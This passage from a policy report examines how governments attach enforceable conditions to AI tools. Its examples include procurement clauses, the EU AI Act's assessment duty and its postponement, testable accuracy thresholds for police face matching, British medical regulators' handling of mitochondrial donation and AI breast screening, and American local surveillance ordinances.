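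A contract can also give a public body the access it needs for testing. Canada's directive encourages departments to use open-source software, which anyone can inspect. If they buy proprietary software, they must keep the right to access and test it. A city without that right may have to accept the vendor's accuracy figures.

These terms matter more when a force buys a ready-made product. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* says that the more ready-made a tool is, the less forces can train it on their own data or modify it to reduce bias. Developing the tool jointly with a supplier gives a force more control, but can take more time and money. A force that buys off the shelf therefore needs to agree beforehand which faults the vendor must fix and by when, because it probably can't fix them itself.

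But the police force, as the customer, decides whether to enforce the contract. If the software misses its accuracy target but the detectives like it, the force can keep paying for it. A resident whom the software misidentifies usually cannot sue under the contract, because they are not a party to it. An oversight board could close this gap by requiring the accuracy clause in every contract and letting only the board excuse a breach.

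A supplier can also set limits on the public body, as when an AI company's terms restrict what a defence ministry may do with its model. But the supplier can relax those terms to keep the customer.

### The European Union's duties before first use

The EU's AI Act, a statute that applies directly in all 27 member states, places two very different conditions on public bodies.

Before deploying a high-risk AI system, a public body must assess how its use could affect people's fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. The duty also applies to private companies that provide public services, but AI for critical infrastructure is exempt. The law firm Freshfields lists what the assessment must cover, including how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something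 goes wrong. In similar cases, the body can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider.

The body then has to notify a national regulator of the results, but it does not need the regulator's permission. Article 27 sets no standard that the results must meet. A police force could conclude that its software will often misidentify people, describe how officers will handle the mistakes, and proceed without breaching the article. It might still breach other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination. Article 27 therefore makes adoption conditional on writing the assessment, whatever the assessment finds.

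Legislators made the assessment easier in 2026. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The EU's AI Office will also supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. These changes avoid duplicate work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without much thought.

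Article 5 is much stricter. It prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a police force that puts mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The ban has exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in certain serious crimes.

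Police can use the exceptions only in a country whose national law allows it and sets detailed rules. A judge or an independent authority must also normally authorise each use in advance, although in an urgent case police may start first if they request authorisation within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* describes. A national parliament and a judge, neither of whom uses the tool, can therefore each refuse permission.

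The Act's penalties are less certain for public bodies than for companies. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the same rule may pay nothing.

The duties started, or will start, at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed several of the dates.

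| Duty | Original start | Current start | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans, including the limits on police live identification | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as policing, including Article 27 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
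| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

A European police force that wants to scan crowds in real time in December 2026 is already subject to the Act's limits. If it wants to search recorded footage for a face, the high-risk rules generally cover it, but they do not yet apply. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

A system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only after a significant change to its design, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The cut-off applies to the date the vendor sold the first unit, so a force that buys an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 could still have until August 2030. The postponement did not change the 2030 deadline, but it gave vendors another 16 months to launch products that qualify for it.

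### How Europe moved its own deadline

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* on 19 November 2025. The new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

The official reasons for the postponement were that technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following these standards. The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. They published the first standard for high-risk AI in October 2026, after the postponement.

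These reasons fit Article 27 less well than they fit the duties on companies. A police force can write down whom its software might harm without an engineering standard. It needs information from the provider and a regulator to notify, so the delays elsewhere had some bearing. But legislators could have kept the original date for at least a basic assessment by public bodies, and they postponed it along with everything else.

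Article 27 was binding on police forces because none of them could cancel it. But the legislature could postpone it, and did so before the duty had applied to anyone. The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and the duty was due to apply in August 2026, which is almost exactly the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. During that time, preparations fell behind and opponents asked for a longer delay.

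Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the postponement, but because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. The heavy duties remain in the law with new dates, which supports her description. That may reassure anyone who wants the duties to last, at least until 2027.

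The episode also weakens the common argument that softer instruments are better because statutes are too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The regulation that relaxed the EU's statute also tightened it by adding the bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The EU needed about eight months from proposal to law, while Canada's planned revision of its directive would have taken about six from the circulated text to publication. One urgent amendment is a poor guide to how fast legislatures usually work, but here the two processes differed mainly in who had to agree. The Treasury Board can change Canada's directive alone, while the EU amendment needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments.

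Article 5 proved more durable than Article 27, although both are in the same statute. One reason may be that Article 5 was already in force, so weakening it would have meant taking away an existing protection. Another may be that government inaction keeps the Article 5 restriction in place but postpones the Article 27 requirement. Police may not use the exceptions for live biometric identification unless their national parliament passes a law on it, whereas public bodies may use high-risk systems without the assessment while legislators delay Article 27. A police force that wants the technology therefore has reason to press for the missing law under Article 5 and to welcome a delay to Article 27.

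The same idea can help a city whose rule depends on a standard that another body hasn't finished. The city could require vendors to meet a national accuracy standard and, until that standard exists, bar any tool from use unless the oversight board approves a test of its own. The city can then update the technical details without amending the ordinance, and a delay in the standard doesn't remove the condition.

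Much of the world's binding AI law depends on the EU's AI Act. In the foreword to Adams and colleagues' index, Vilas Dhar attributes to the Act roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the first edition. The index's data end in September 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, and some of those protections will not apply until December 2027 or later.

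### Should the user of a tool write its conditions?

The main argument against letting users write their own rules is about incentives. A police force gains from every case that a tool helps to solve, while the people the tool misidentifies bear most of the harm. A force that writes the rules also decides what words like "proportionate" mean and when an exception is justified. This matters even if the force acts in good faith, because detectives who have seen a tool catch a murderer are likely to believe its risks are worth taking.

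The bodies that use AI nevertheless write much of the material in these oversight systems. In Canada, the senior official in charge of a program is normally responsible for assessing the program's AI system. Under Article 27, the body that wants to deploy a tool assesses it. New Zealand's specialist unit is at arm's length from the staff who propose a tool, but everyone in the chain of approval works for the police.

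This makes sense because outsiders don't know how the work is done. Only the force knows whether officers will have ten seconds or ten minutes to check a match. Canada's experience suggests that the mix of people also matters. IT departments often carried out the early assessments, and officials told the World Privacy Forum that quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part. An outside board without such expertise may approve whatever the police recommend, or fail to notice what it is approving, as Seattle's council did with its drones.

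Outsiders also have interests. The EU's legislators, who did not use high-risk AI in policing themselves, were under pressure to reduce costs for companies. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presented the amendments as support for businesses. A ministry that has promised savings from AI may want a tool more than the police force that has to use it.

So the argument doesn't justify keeping users out of the drafting. It applies most strongly to approving a tool and granting waivers, where self-interested users can cancel a condition altogether. The Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework*, a preliminary draft for American lawmakers, divides the work this way. Police agencies would write use policies, which state what a tool may be used for, by whom and with what data. They would assess the tool's benefits and risks with a state regulator and would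 need approval before deploying it. The framework is still a draft, so there are no results to examine yet.

A police force without an outside regulator can easily copy part of this arrangement. New Zealand's police, for instance, could send every high-risk proposal to their expert panel and publish their reasons whenever they reject its advice. The police would still make the decision, but they could no longer choose which high-risk proposals the experts see.

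## Writing conditions that a tool can fail: lessons from medicine

A condition that every tool meets is of little use to an expert panel. "The tool must be fair and accurate" is such a condition, because a vendor can nearly always find a measure on which the tool looks accurate and a group that it treats well. Before a panel can reject a tool, someone has to write down what counts as failing. Medical regulators have long done this, and two British cases, a fertility treatment and AI for breast screening, show what it can achieve.

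### From a principle to a pass mark

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, describe how a buyer can turn an ethical principle into a requirement, then a contract clause, and finally a test that the system must pass before the buyer accepts it. The principle of human control, for example, becomes a clause requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. An override can be useless if the interface is poor or staff have no time, so Abbasi and colleagues want representative users to try it in realistic scenarios. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a real purchase.

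A test also needs a pass mark. The table uses invented numbers to turn "fair and accurate" into pass marks for the city police force that wants to match faces in camera footage against its booking photographs.

| Part of the condition | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A false lead, meaning that the software proposes someone who is not the person in the image |
| Threshold | At most 1 false lead per 1,000 searches, separately for women and men with lighter and darker skin |
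| Comparison | On 1,000 other images, of people who are in the database, the software must identify more of them than detectives do with their present methods |
| Test population | Stills from the city's own cameras, showing people who are not in the database |
| Judge | A laboratory that the oversight board chooses and the vendor does not pay |
| Consequence of failure | The police may not use the software, and the vendor may try again after six months, on new images |

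The board can work out the threshold from the harm it is willing to accept. If the police expect to run 2,000 searches a year for people who are not in the database, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about two false leads. The board must then decide whether two a year is tolerable, given how carefully detectives will check each lead.

"Fair" now means specifically that the same limit applies to all four groups, which leaves out other things people mean by the word. If most searches concern Black suspects, Black residents will bear most of the false leads even when the error rates are equal. A board that worries about this needs another condition that restricts which searches the police may run.

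### How many cases a test needs

A test can show that an error is rare only if it includes many cases. If a tool makes no errors in n tries, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Milwaukee's police used face matching in 18 investigations. Even if the software had been right every time, that record would be compatible with a true error rate of 15%.

Suppose the board must be 95% confident that the software's false-lead rate is no higher than 1 per 1,000 before passing it. The table shows how many false leads the board could allow in tests of different sizes, and how likely each of three tools would be to pass.

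| Searches | False leads allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 per 1,000 | If it is 0.5 per 1,000 | If it is 0.2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | Over 99% |

In a test of 3,000 searches, a tool with half the error rate the board allows would still fail about four times out of five. The board could be more lenient and pass any tool whose observed error rate is within the limit. But then a tool with twice the allowed error rate would pass a test of 1,000 searches about 40% of the time.

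The limit applies to four groups, so a test needs 20,000 searches for each group, or 80,000 in all, ideally of different people. Few cities could collect that many images. A city could share a test with others or accept a looser limit. Either is better than announcing a strict limit and checking it on a few hundred faces.

### What vendors report about themselves

A cheaper option is to ask the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a standard form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions. More than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them.

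Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. Twenty-two got the lowest possible score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

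Vendors did better at describing what their tools were for, and 16 got the top score on that. This fits the interviews, in which several vendors said they saw their forms as a way to attract customers. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry. One vendor answered the form's question about performance with the percentage by which its product cut report-writing time. The coalition's own review mostly checks that the form is complete.

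The sample is small and comes from one coalition, and few of the examples concern policing. Still, vendors of police software probably have at least as much incentive to leave out bad results. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, and a buyer can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. A city could use the forms to decide what its own test should cover, but it would still need to run the test.

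### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria are small structures that produce much of a cell's energy. They contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA, which carries nearly all of a person's genes, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. They can do this before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or shortly after (pronuclear transfer). The transfer usually carries over a small amount of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA.

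British law barred clinics from offering mitochondrial donation. It is a crime to carry it out without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, and the HFEA could not license treatment with eggs or embryos whose DNA had been altered. A 2008 amendment let Parliament make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease.

In 2011 the government asked the HFEA to review the science. The HFEA's expert panel saw no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but there was little evidence of any kind. The panel listed experiments it considered critical before any patient was treated. One was to try spindle transfer on human eggs that researchers then fertilised normally instead of activating artificially. Another was to compare embryos after pronuclear transfer with embryos from ordinary fertility treatment.

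The panel also asked for tests of pronuclear transfer in monkeys or other primates, but it dropped the request in 2013 as "both difficult and unnecessary" given new evidence. The other two experiments were still unfinished when the panel reported again in HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014). The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, argued that a parliamentary vote would be premature, according to Bionity's *UK Agency's Update on "Three-Person IVF" Leaves Safety Questions Unresolved*.

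Parliament voted for the regulations anyway in February 2015, and they took effect that October. Clinics still could not apply for a licence until the HFEA was satisfied that the techniques were safe and effective enough, so the panel went back to its list. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) reports that researchers had made good progress on the experiments and that less than 2% of the mitochondrial DNA in the new embryos came from the mother.

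But in some stem cell lines grown from such embryos, the mother's mitochondrial DNA increased again and could approach 100%. The increase occurred in one of eight lines in one study, one of five in another and three of 18 in a third. The panel could not rule out the same "reversion" in a child.

The panel had not set a numerical limit for this in advance. The list made it easy to check whether scientists had done the experiments, but the panel had to use its judgement about the results. It decided that clinics should at first offer the technique only to women for whom the existing alternative, testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, was unsuitable or unlikely to work. Clinics should also offer tests during pregnancy and encourage families to take part in long-term follow-up.

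A clinic in Newcastle got the first licence in 2017, and the HFEA approved the first patients in 2018, according to GB News' *Babies born from 3 people's DNA in IVF breakthrough*. The HFEA decides on each patient separately, and announced in July 2025 that it had approved 35 by the first of that month. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that 22 women had started or completed pronuclear transfer, leading to eight live births, and that all the children were healthy at birth.

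EMJ's *Eight Babies Born After Mitochondrial Donation in Groundbreaking IVF Procedure* reports that the treatment reduced the mother's faulty DNA by 95–100% in six of the babies but by only 77–88% in the other two. None of the eight had signs of mitochondrial disease, but the oldest was only a little over two. The higher levels of faulty DNA in two of the babies are a reason to take the panel's worry about reversion seriously.

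Seven years passed between the panel's first list and the first approved patients. Researchers were still developing the techniques, and treatment was illegal until October 2015, so the conditions did not cause all of the delay. After that date, the main obstacle was the HFEA's judgement on safety, so the wait until 2017 is better evidence that the conditions had an effect. Meanwhile, a team outside Britain reported a birth after spindle transfer, in a conference abstract that left out the full methods.

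The conditions also excluded people. The regulations do not allow clinics to use mitochondrial donation to treat infertility, and women who could rely on embryo testing could not have the treatment either. The regulations also do not cover polar body transfer, a related technique that the panel thought very promising.

The conditions probably also made it easier for Parliament to legalise the treatment. Members could vote for it with critical experiments outstanding because the HFEA would check the results later. The conditions therefore helped legitimise the decision, but the check was real and limited who got the treatment.

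The arrangement was weaker at making results public. The public first learned of the births from the Guardian in 2023, and few details about the children's health were available until 2025, as Scientific American reported. A condition requiring the clinic to publish its results by a fixed date would have let outsiders judge the treatment sooner.

### What British breast screening asked of AI

In British breast screening, two experts read each mammogram, and a third expert or a panel settles disagreements. AI could take over some of the reading, but local services may not simply buy it, because the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on national screening programmes, treats any use of AI as a "major modification" that it must review first (*Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI*, 2021).

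*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) then set out the evidence developers would need. They had to test their software on British mammograms that they had not used for training, with no extra cancers added to the sample. The software had to stay the same throughout the study and be compared with the existing system of two readers and arbitration. The study also had to be large enough for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be acceptable, both for the share of cancers found and for the share of healthy women correctly cleared. Officials did not specify an acceptable figure for either.

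In November 2021 the UK National Screening Committee declined to recommend AI for reading mammograms. Its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) explains that the evidence was of very low quality and that there were no good British studies. No study had followed women through screening to compare a service that used AI with current practice, so nobody knew how the people reading the mammograms would react to the software.

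The manufacturer Hologic accepted that the lack of British data ruled out immediate use, but it pointed to a shortage of radiologists and urged the committee to introduce AI gradually, starting with sorting mammograms by risk. The committee applied its conditions and refused, replying that a gradual introduction was unlikely to be feasible because each use of AI raises different problems that need studies first.

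The committee also warned against reusing the same test images too often. If a developer tries many versions of its software on the same images and keeps the one with the best score, the software will work less well in practice than it did on the test. The rewritten police condition therefore requires new images for a second attempt.

Officials later withdrew the interim guidance in favour of a formal position based on the evidence review. *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (UK National Screening Committee, 2023) kept the committee's main comparison, under which AI must find at least as many cancers as current practice and be just as good at recognising a normal mammogram. The committee also sponsored a call for the kind of study it had found missing.

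### The Swedish trial

Sweden finished its trial, MASAI, first. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These are often cancers that screening missed. The researchers decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could be confident that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because the new method only has to be not much worse than the old one.

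*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed narrowly, because the top of that interval was below the limit of 1.20.

AI passed only narrowly because interval cancers are rare. Almost 106,000 women had only 175 of them, 82 with AI and 93 without. With half as many women and the same rates, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and AI would have failed. By the same rough calculation, even at the trial's actual size, an AI system exactly as good as double reading would have had less than a one in four chance of passing.

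ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, promoted the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. There were 12% fewer in the sample, but the confidence interval includes both no difference and a moderate increase. The trial is good evidence that AI is not much worse on this outcome, but it does not establish that AI is better.

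Other results were clearly favourable. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. False positives did not increase. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, though, which is one reason the interval cancers matter.

Many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI before the researchers announced the final result. The regions had the earlier findings on detection and workload, but they did not wait for the outcome that the researchers had chosen as the main test.

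### The British trial

Britain's trial, EDITH, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. When the government announced the trial in early 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. The trial is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, who take part unless they opt out.

The researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods. On some days, two experts read the mammograms as usual. On others, AI replaces the second reader. On the rest, AI reads first, then one expert reads the mammograms it rates low-risk and two read those it rates high-risk. At least one human expert reads every mammogram under all three methods.

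*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), a public registry entry that the researchers filed before recruiting anyone, sets two pass marks. The researchers will count a gain of at least one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as meaningful, a figure they took from MASAI. AI must also lead to no more than two additional recalls for further tests per 1,000 women, a limit the researchers agreed on with representatives of patients and the public.

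These conditions are excellent compared with "fair and accurate", but they have two weaknesses. The trial tests whether AI finds more cancers, while the committee asked in 2023 only that it find at least as many. A system that found the same number with much less work would fail the trial's condition but meet the committee's. The registry entry does not specify what should happen in that case.

The researchers will publish their main analysis about three years before they finish counting interval cancers. If that analysis shows that AI found more cancers, ministers and hospitals will want to adopt it immediately, even though officials called interval cancers a key outcome in 2021. The committee could avoid an argument by deciding now whether to wait for the interval cancer count.

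The NHS will change its breast cancer screening procedure only if the evidence shows that AI is as safe and effective as current practice, according to a Cambridge University statement reported by Zhang (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. As of December 2026, some Swedish regions use AI in routine screening, while Britain has only begun recruiting for its national trial, which it expects to take years.

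This caution may do considerable harm. About 2.1 million women have breast screening in Britain each year. If AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, each year of waiting means screening misses about 2,100 cancers it could have caught, though some of those would have been harmless. But MASAI tested one company's product in one country, and EDITH will test whether several products work with British equipment and staff.

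### Approving first and collecting the evidence later

Regulators sometimes approve a product based on early evidence, on the condition that the company provides better evidence later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses. For example, the FDA can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, which makes it reasonably likely that patients will live longer. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

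*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years.

| What had happened | Approvals out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The FDA made the approval permanent | 29 (63%) |
| The approval ended in withdrawal | 10 (22%) |
| The question was still open | 7 (15%) |
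| A confirmatory trial showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 (43%) |

The FDA made 29 approvals permanent, but only 20 drugs had been shown to help patients live longer or better. At least nine approvals became permanent without such proof, often because the drug delayed tumour growth. The unproven drugs may still help, and people with a fatal cancer may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to a long wait. But fewer than half of the drugs approved on a promise of later evidence were shown to benefit patients in these ways, even with a powerful regulator in charge.

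Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, which makes it harder for a company to neglect a trial it has promised.

Britain has a similar scheme for medical technology. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, began "early value assessments" in 2022. NICE can recommend a promising product for use while the company collects the missing evidence under a published plan, or restrict it to research. In September 2023 it recommended nine AI products that help plan radiotherapy, provided that a professional checks their output. In the same month, it said that AI that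 looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays should be used only in research. NICE can refuse tools under the scheme, but the scheme is too new to have a record like the one for American cancer drugs.

A vendor has a strong reason to finish a trial if it must prove its tool works before public bodies can adopt it. Once the tool is in use, the vendor benefits from delay, because the trial can only lead to it keeping or losing the permission it already has. A public body that needs a tool urgently can restore some of that incentive by giving the permission an expiry date.

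### What does not carry over to policing or defence

Doctors broadly agree on what a screening test is for, and a biopsy can usually show whether a suspicious area was cancer. There is no such agreement about police tools. Some people would count an arrest as a success, while others would count only a sound conviction, or would object to the search itself. It is also harder to check whether a match was correct. If an innocent person pleads guilty after a false match, the police will record the match as correct.

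A patient in Cambridgeshire can opt out of EDITH and still have her mammogram, and if she takes part, she stands to benefit from better screening. A suspect can't opt out of a face search, so a police trial cannot rely on the consent of the people it affects and needs stronger justification from outside the force.

Medicine also has regulators that can refuse permission. A clinic that offered mitochondrial donation without a licence would commit a crime. Police forces in England and Wales get ethical advice on AI, but a chief constable may reject it, so a force can run an excellent trial and ignore the result.

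Defence ministries have further difficulties. They keep many results secret, they cannot randomly assign battles to two methods, and an enemy will try to make a system fail in ways that no test covered.

Some of the methods carry over from medicine to policing. Police forces can register a pass mark before a trial, as the EDITH researchers did, and have an independent laboratory measure errors on images where the right answer is known. They could also randomly assign suitable investigations to face matching or to ordinary detective work, and count how often detectives in each group pursued the wrong person. One force would rarely have enough cases to learn much from this. If each force had 18 investigations, as Milwaukee did, dozens would have to pool their results.

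## Requiring a vote before purchase: American surveillance ordinances

American police departments usually decide for themselves which surveillance technology to buy, as Fidler explained in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing* (2020). In about two dozen places, though, laws known as surveillance ordinances require a department to win a vote of the elected council first. This gives local politicians a power to refuse, a little like the British fertility regulator's. The ordinances cover AI tools such as face matching, plate readers and gunshot detectors, along with ordinary cameras and tracking devices. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes a similar procedure, modelled on the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for any algorithm a city department wants to adopt.

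### From impact report to lawsuit

The campaign for these laws began in 2014, when California branches of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted a model ordinance. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first one in June 2016. Fidler counted 14 places with similar rules by September 2020, and the ACLU of Georgia has since counted 26, with nearly 18 million residents.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns for the ordinances, has described how they work. The table combines its description with two comparisons from 2021, the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* and DeGroff and Cahn's *New CCOPS on the Beat*.

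| Step | What normally happens | How places differ |
|---|---|---|
| Impact report | The department describes the tool, its purpose and its likely effects on residents | Seattle also requires an assessment of the effects on equity |
| Draft use policy | The department proposes what staff may do with the tool and its data | Until December 2024, a city committee developed San Francisco's policies from the impact reports |
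| Public notice | The city publishes both documents and invites comments | Davis, California, allows 30 days before the hearing |
| Advisory review | A committee recommends approval, changes or refusal | Only four of 16 laws provided for an independent review |
| Council vote | The council approves, amends or refuses | New York's council has no vote and can only require reports |
| Later reports | The department reports on its use of the tool, usually every year | In Yellow Springs, Ohio, the council must then end or change any use that no longer meets its standard |
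| Lawsuit | Residents can ask a court to enforce the ordinance | Palo Alto, California, rules this out |

The council must vote before the police can buy surveillance technology, and the use policy it adopts sets conditions on how they use it. The vote requirement and the policy both bind the police because only the council can change them.

Most ordinances require the vote before the purchase. The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) would require it before a department asks vendors for proposals, when staff have little invested in any product. It would also require a new vote before a department used an existing tool for a new purpose.

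The ordinances set a procedure for approving surveillance tools but no measurable threshold that a tool must meet. Oakland's council, for example, must find that a tool's benefits outweigh its costs and that no alternative would do the job for less money or with less harm to civil liberties. Two councillors can read the same report and disagree about whether a tool meets that standard. A council that wanted a firmer limit could write a maximum error rate into the use policy.

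The ordinances differ in how much pressure a lawsuit puts on a city. Some require residents to warn the city before suing and let it avoid the case by correcting the violation. EFF thinks this encourages departments to ignore the law until someone threatens to sue. Oakland's ordinance has no such clause and lets people collect damages if the city unlawfully surveils them. Berkeley caps damages at $15,000. In Somerville, Massachusetts, courts must exclude evidence that officials collect in violation of the ordinance, which would matter more to detectives than a fine.

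### Emergencies and equipment already in use

Fourteen of the 16 laws in the Belfer Center's comparison had exceptions for situations such as emergencies, software patches or large events. San Francisco defines an emergency narrowly, as an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its departments must stop using the tool within seven days and report to the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, within 60 days. Yellow Springs allows only four days of use. Other cities also include damage to property in their definitions, and EFF warns that police facing a large protest can always claim that property is at risk.

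Detroit's council passed a surveillance ordinance in 2021, after years of protest over face-matching software. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council handles approval in closed session. An emergency exception on these terms nearly lets the police grant their own waivers.

Five of the 16 laws did not apply to equipment that departments already had. The effect of the others depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Davis gave departments four months to submit a policy for each existing tool and required them to stop using any tool whose policy the council did not approve within four regular meetings. San Francisco, by contrast, lets departments keep using existing equipment until the Board decides.

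### What councils have approved

Councils have rarely rejected proposals permanently. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that campaigners used to promote a similar law in Portland, Oregon, counted one permanent rejection across seven California jurisdictions by January 2022. None of the seven had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. Councils sent several other proposals back to staff and usually amended policies before approving them.

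According to the fact sheet, Santa Clara County's use policies covered more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about 10 policies each. The seven places had therefore dealt with roughly 190 technologies and permanently refused one.

The fact sheet also reports that no employee had been disciplined and that residents had started only three legal actions, and cites this as a sign that staff follow the rules. The same figures would also be consistent with a law that nobody enforces. The fact sheet draws on work by Secure Justice, a privacy group that had sued Oakland the year before over police violations of the ordinance.

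Some ordinances had hardly operated. Of the 14 places Fidler examined, seven were actively overseeing surveillance, four were not, two had laws too new to judge, and one could not be checked from public documents. The inactive places were mostly small, and Fidler suggests they may have had little to review. The Belfer Center's comparison is less reassuring because its author could find annual reports for 2020 from only five of the 15 places that required them.

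According to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none by September 2021. Its advisory group wanted the police to use plate-reader data only in criminal investigations and delete it after 45 days. The final policy limited access to specific investigations but set a 90-day retention period. When the city later approved police cameras as a pilot, it required evaluation reports at the end of 2025 and 2026.

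Nobody seems to have updated the California count, but some later votes have been closer. San Diego's council voted 5–3 in December 2025 to let the police keep all their surveillance tools. Nashville has had an ordinance since 2017, and its council rejected legislation on the police camera-sharing system Fusus in December 2024. The mayor complained that the police would also lose Fusus tools they already used to dispatch officers (Kennedy, 2024).

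There also appears to be no published study that compares adoption in cities with and without ordinances. In December 2025, EFF reported that at least 23 places had ended, cancelled or rejected contracts for Flock's plate readers that year. None of the eight places it named was among the 16 with ordinances in the Belfer Center's comparison. This is a crude substitute for a study, because so few American cities have an ordinance that eight chosen at random would probably include none. EFF's list does show that a council can refuse a tool without an ordinance.

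### San Francisco's backlog

San Francisco has the best-documented ordinance because the city's auditors examined it. The law, passed in June 2019, also banned city departments from using facial recognition. Departments had to list their existing surveillance technologies by August and submit a use policy for each by late December.

The Board adopted its first use policy in July 2021. By August 2024 it had approved 53, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). But 31 technologies that the city had used since before the law still had no approved policy. The police owned 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots, though they had policies for plate readers, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras.

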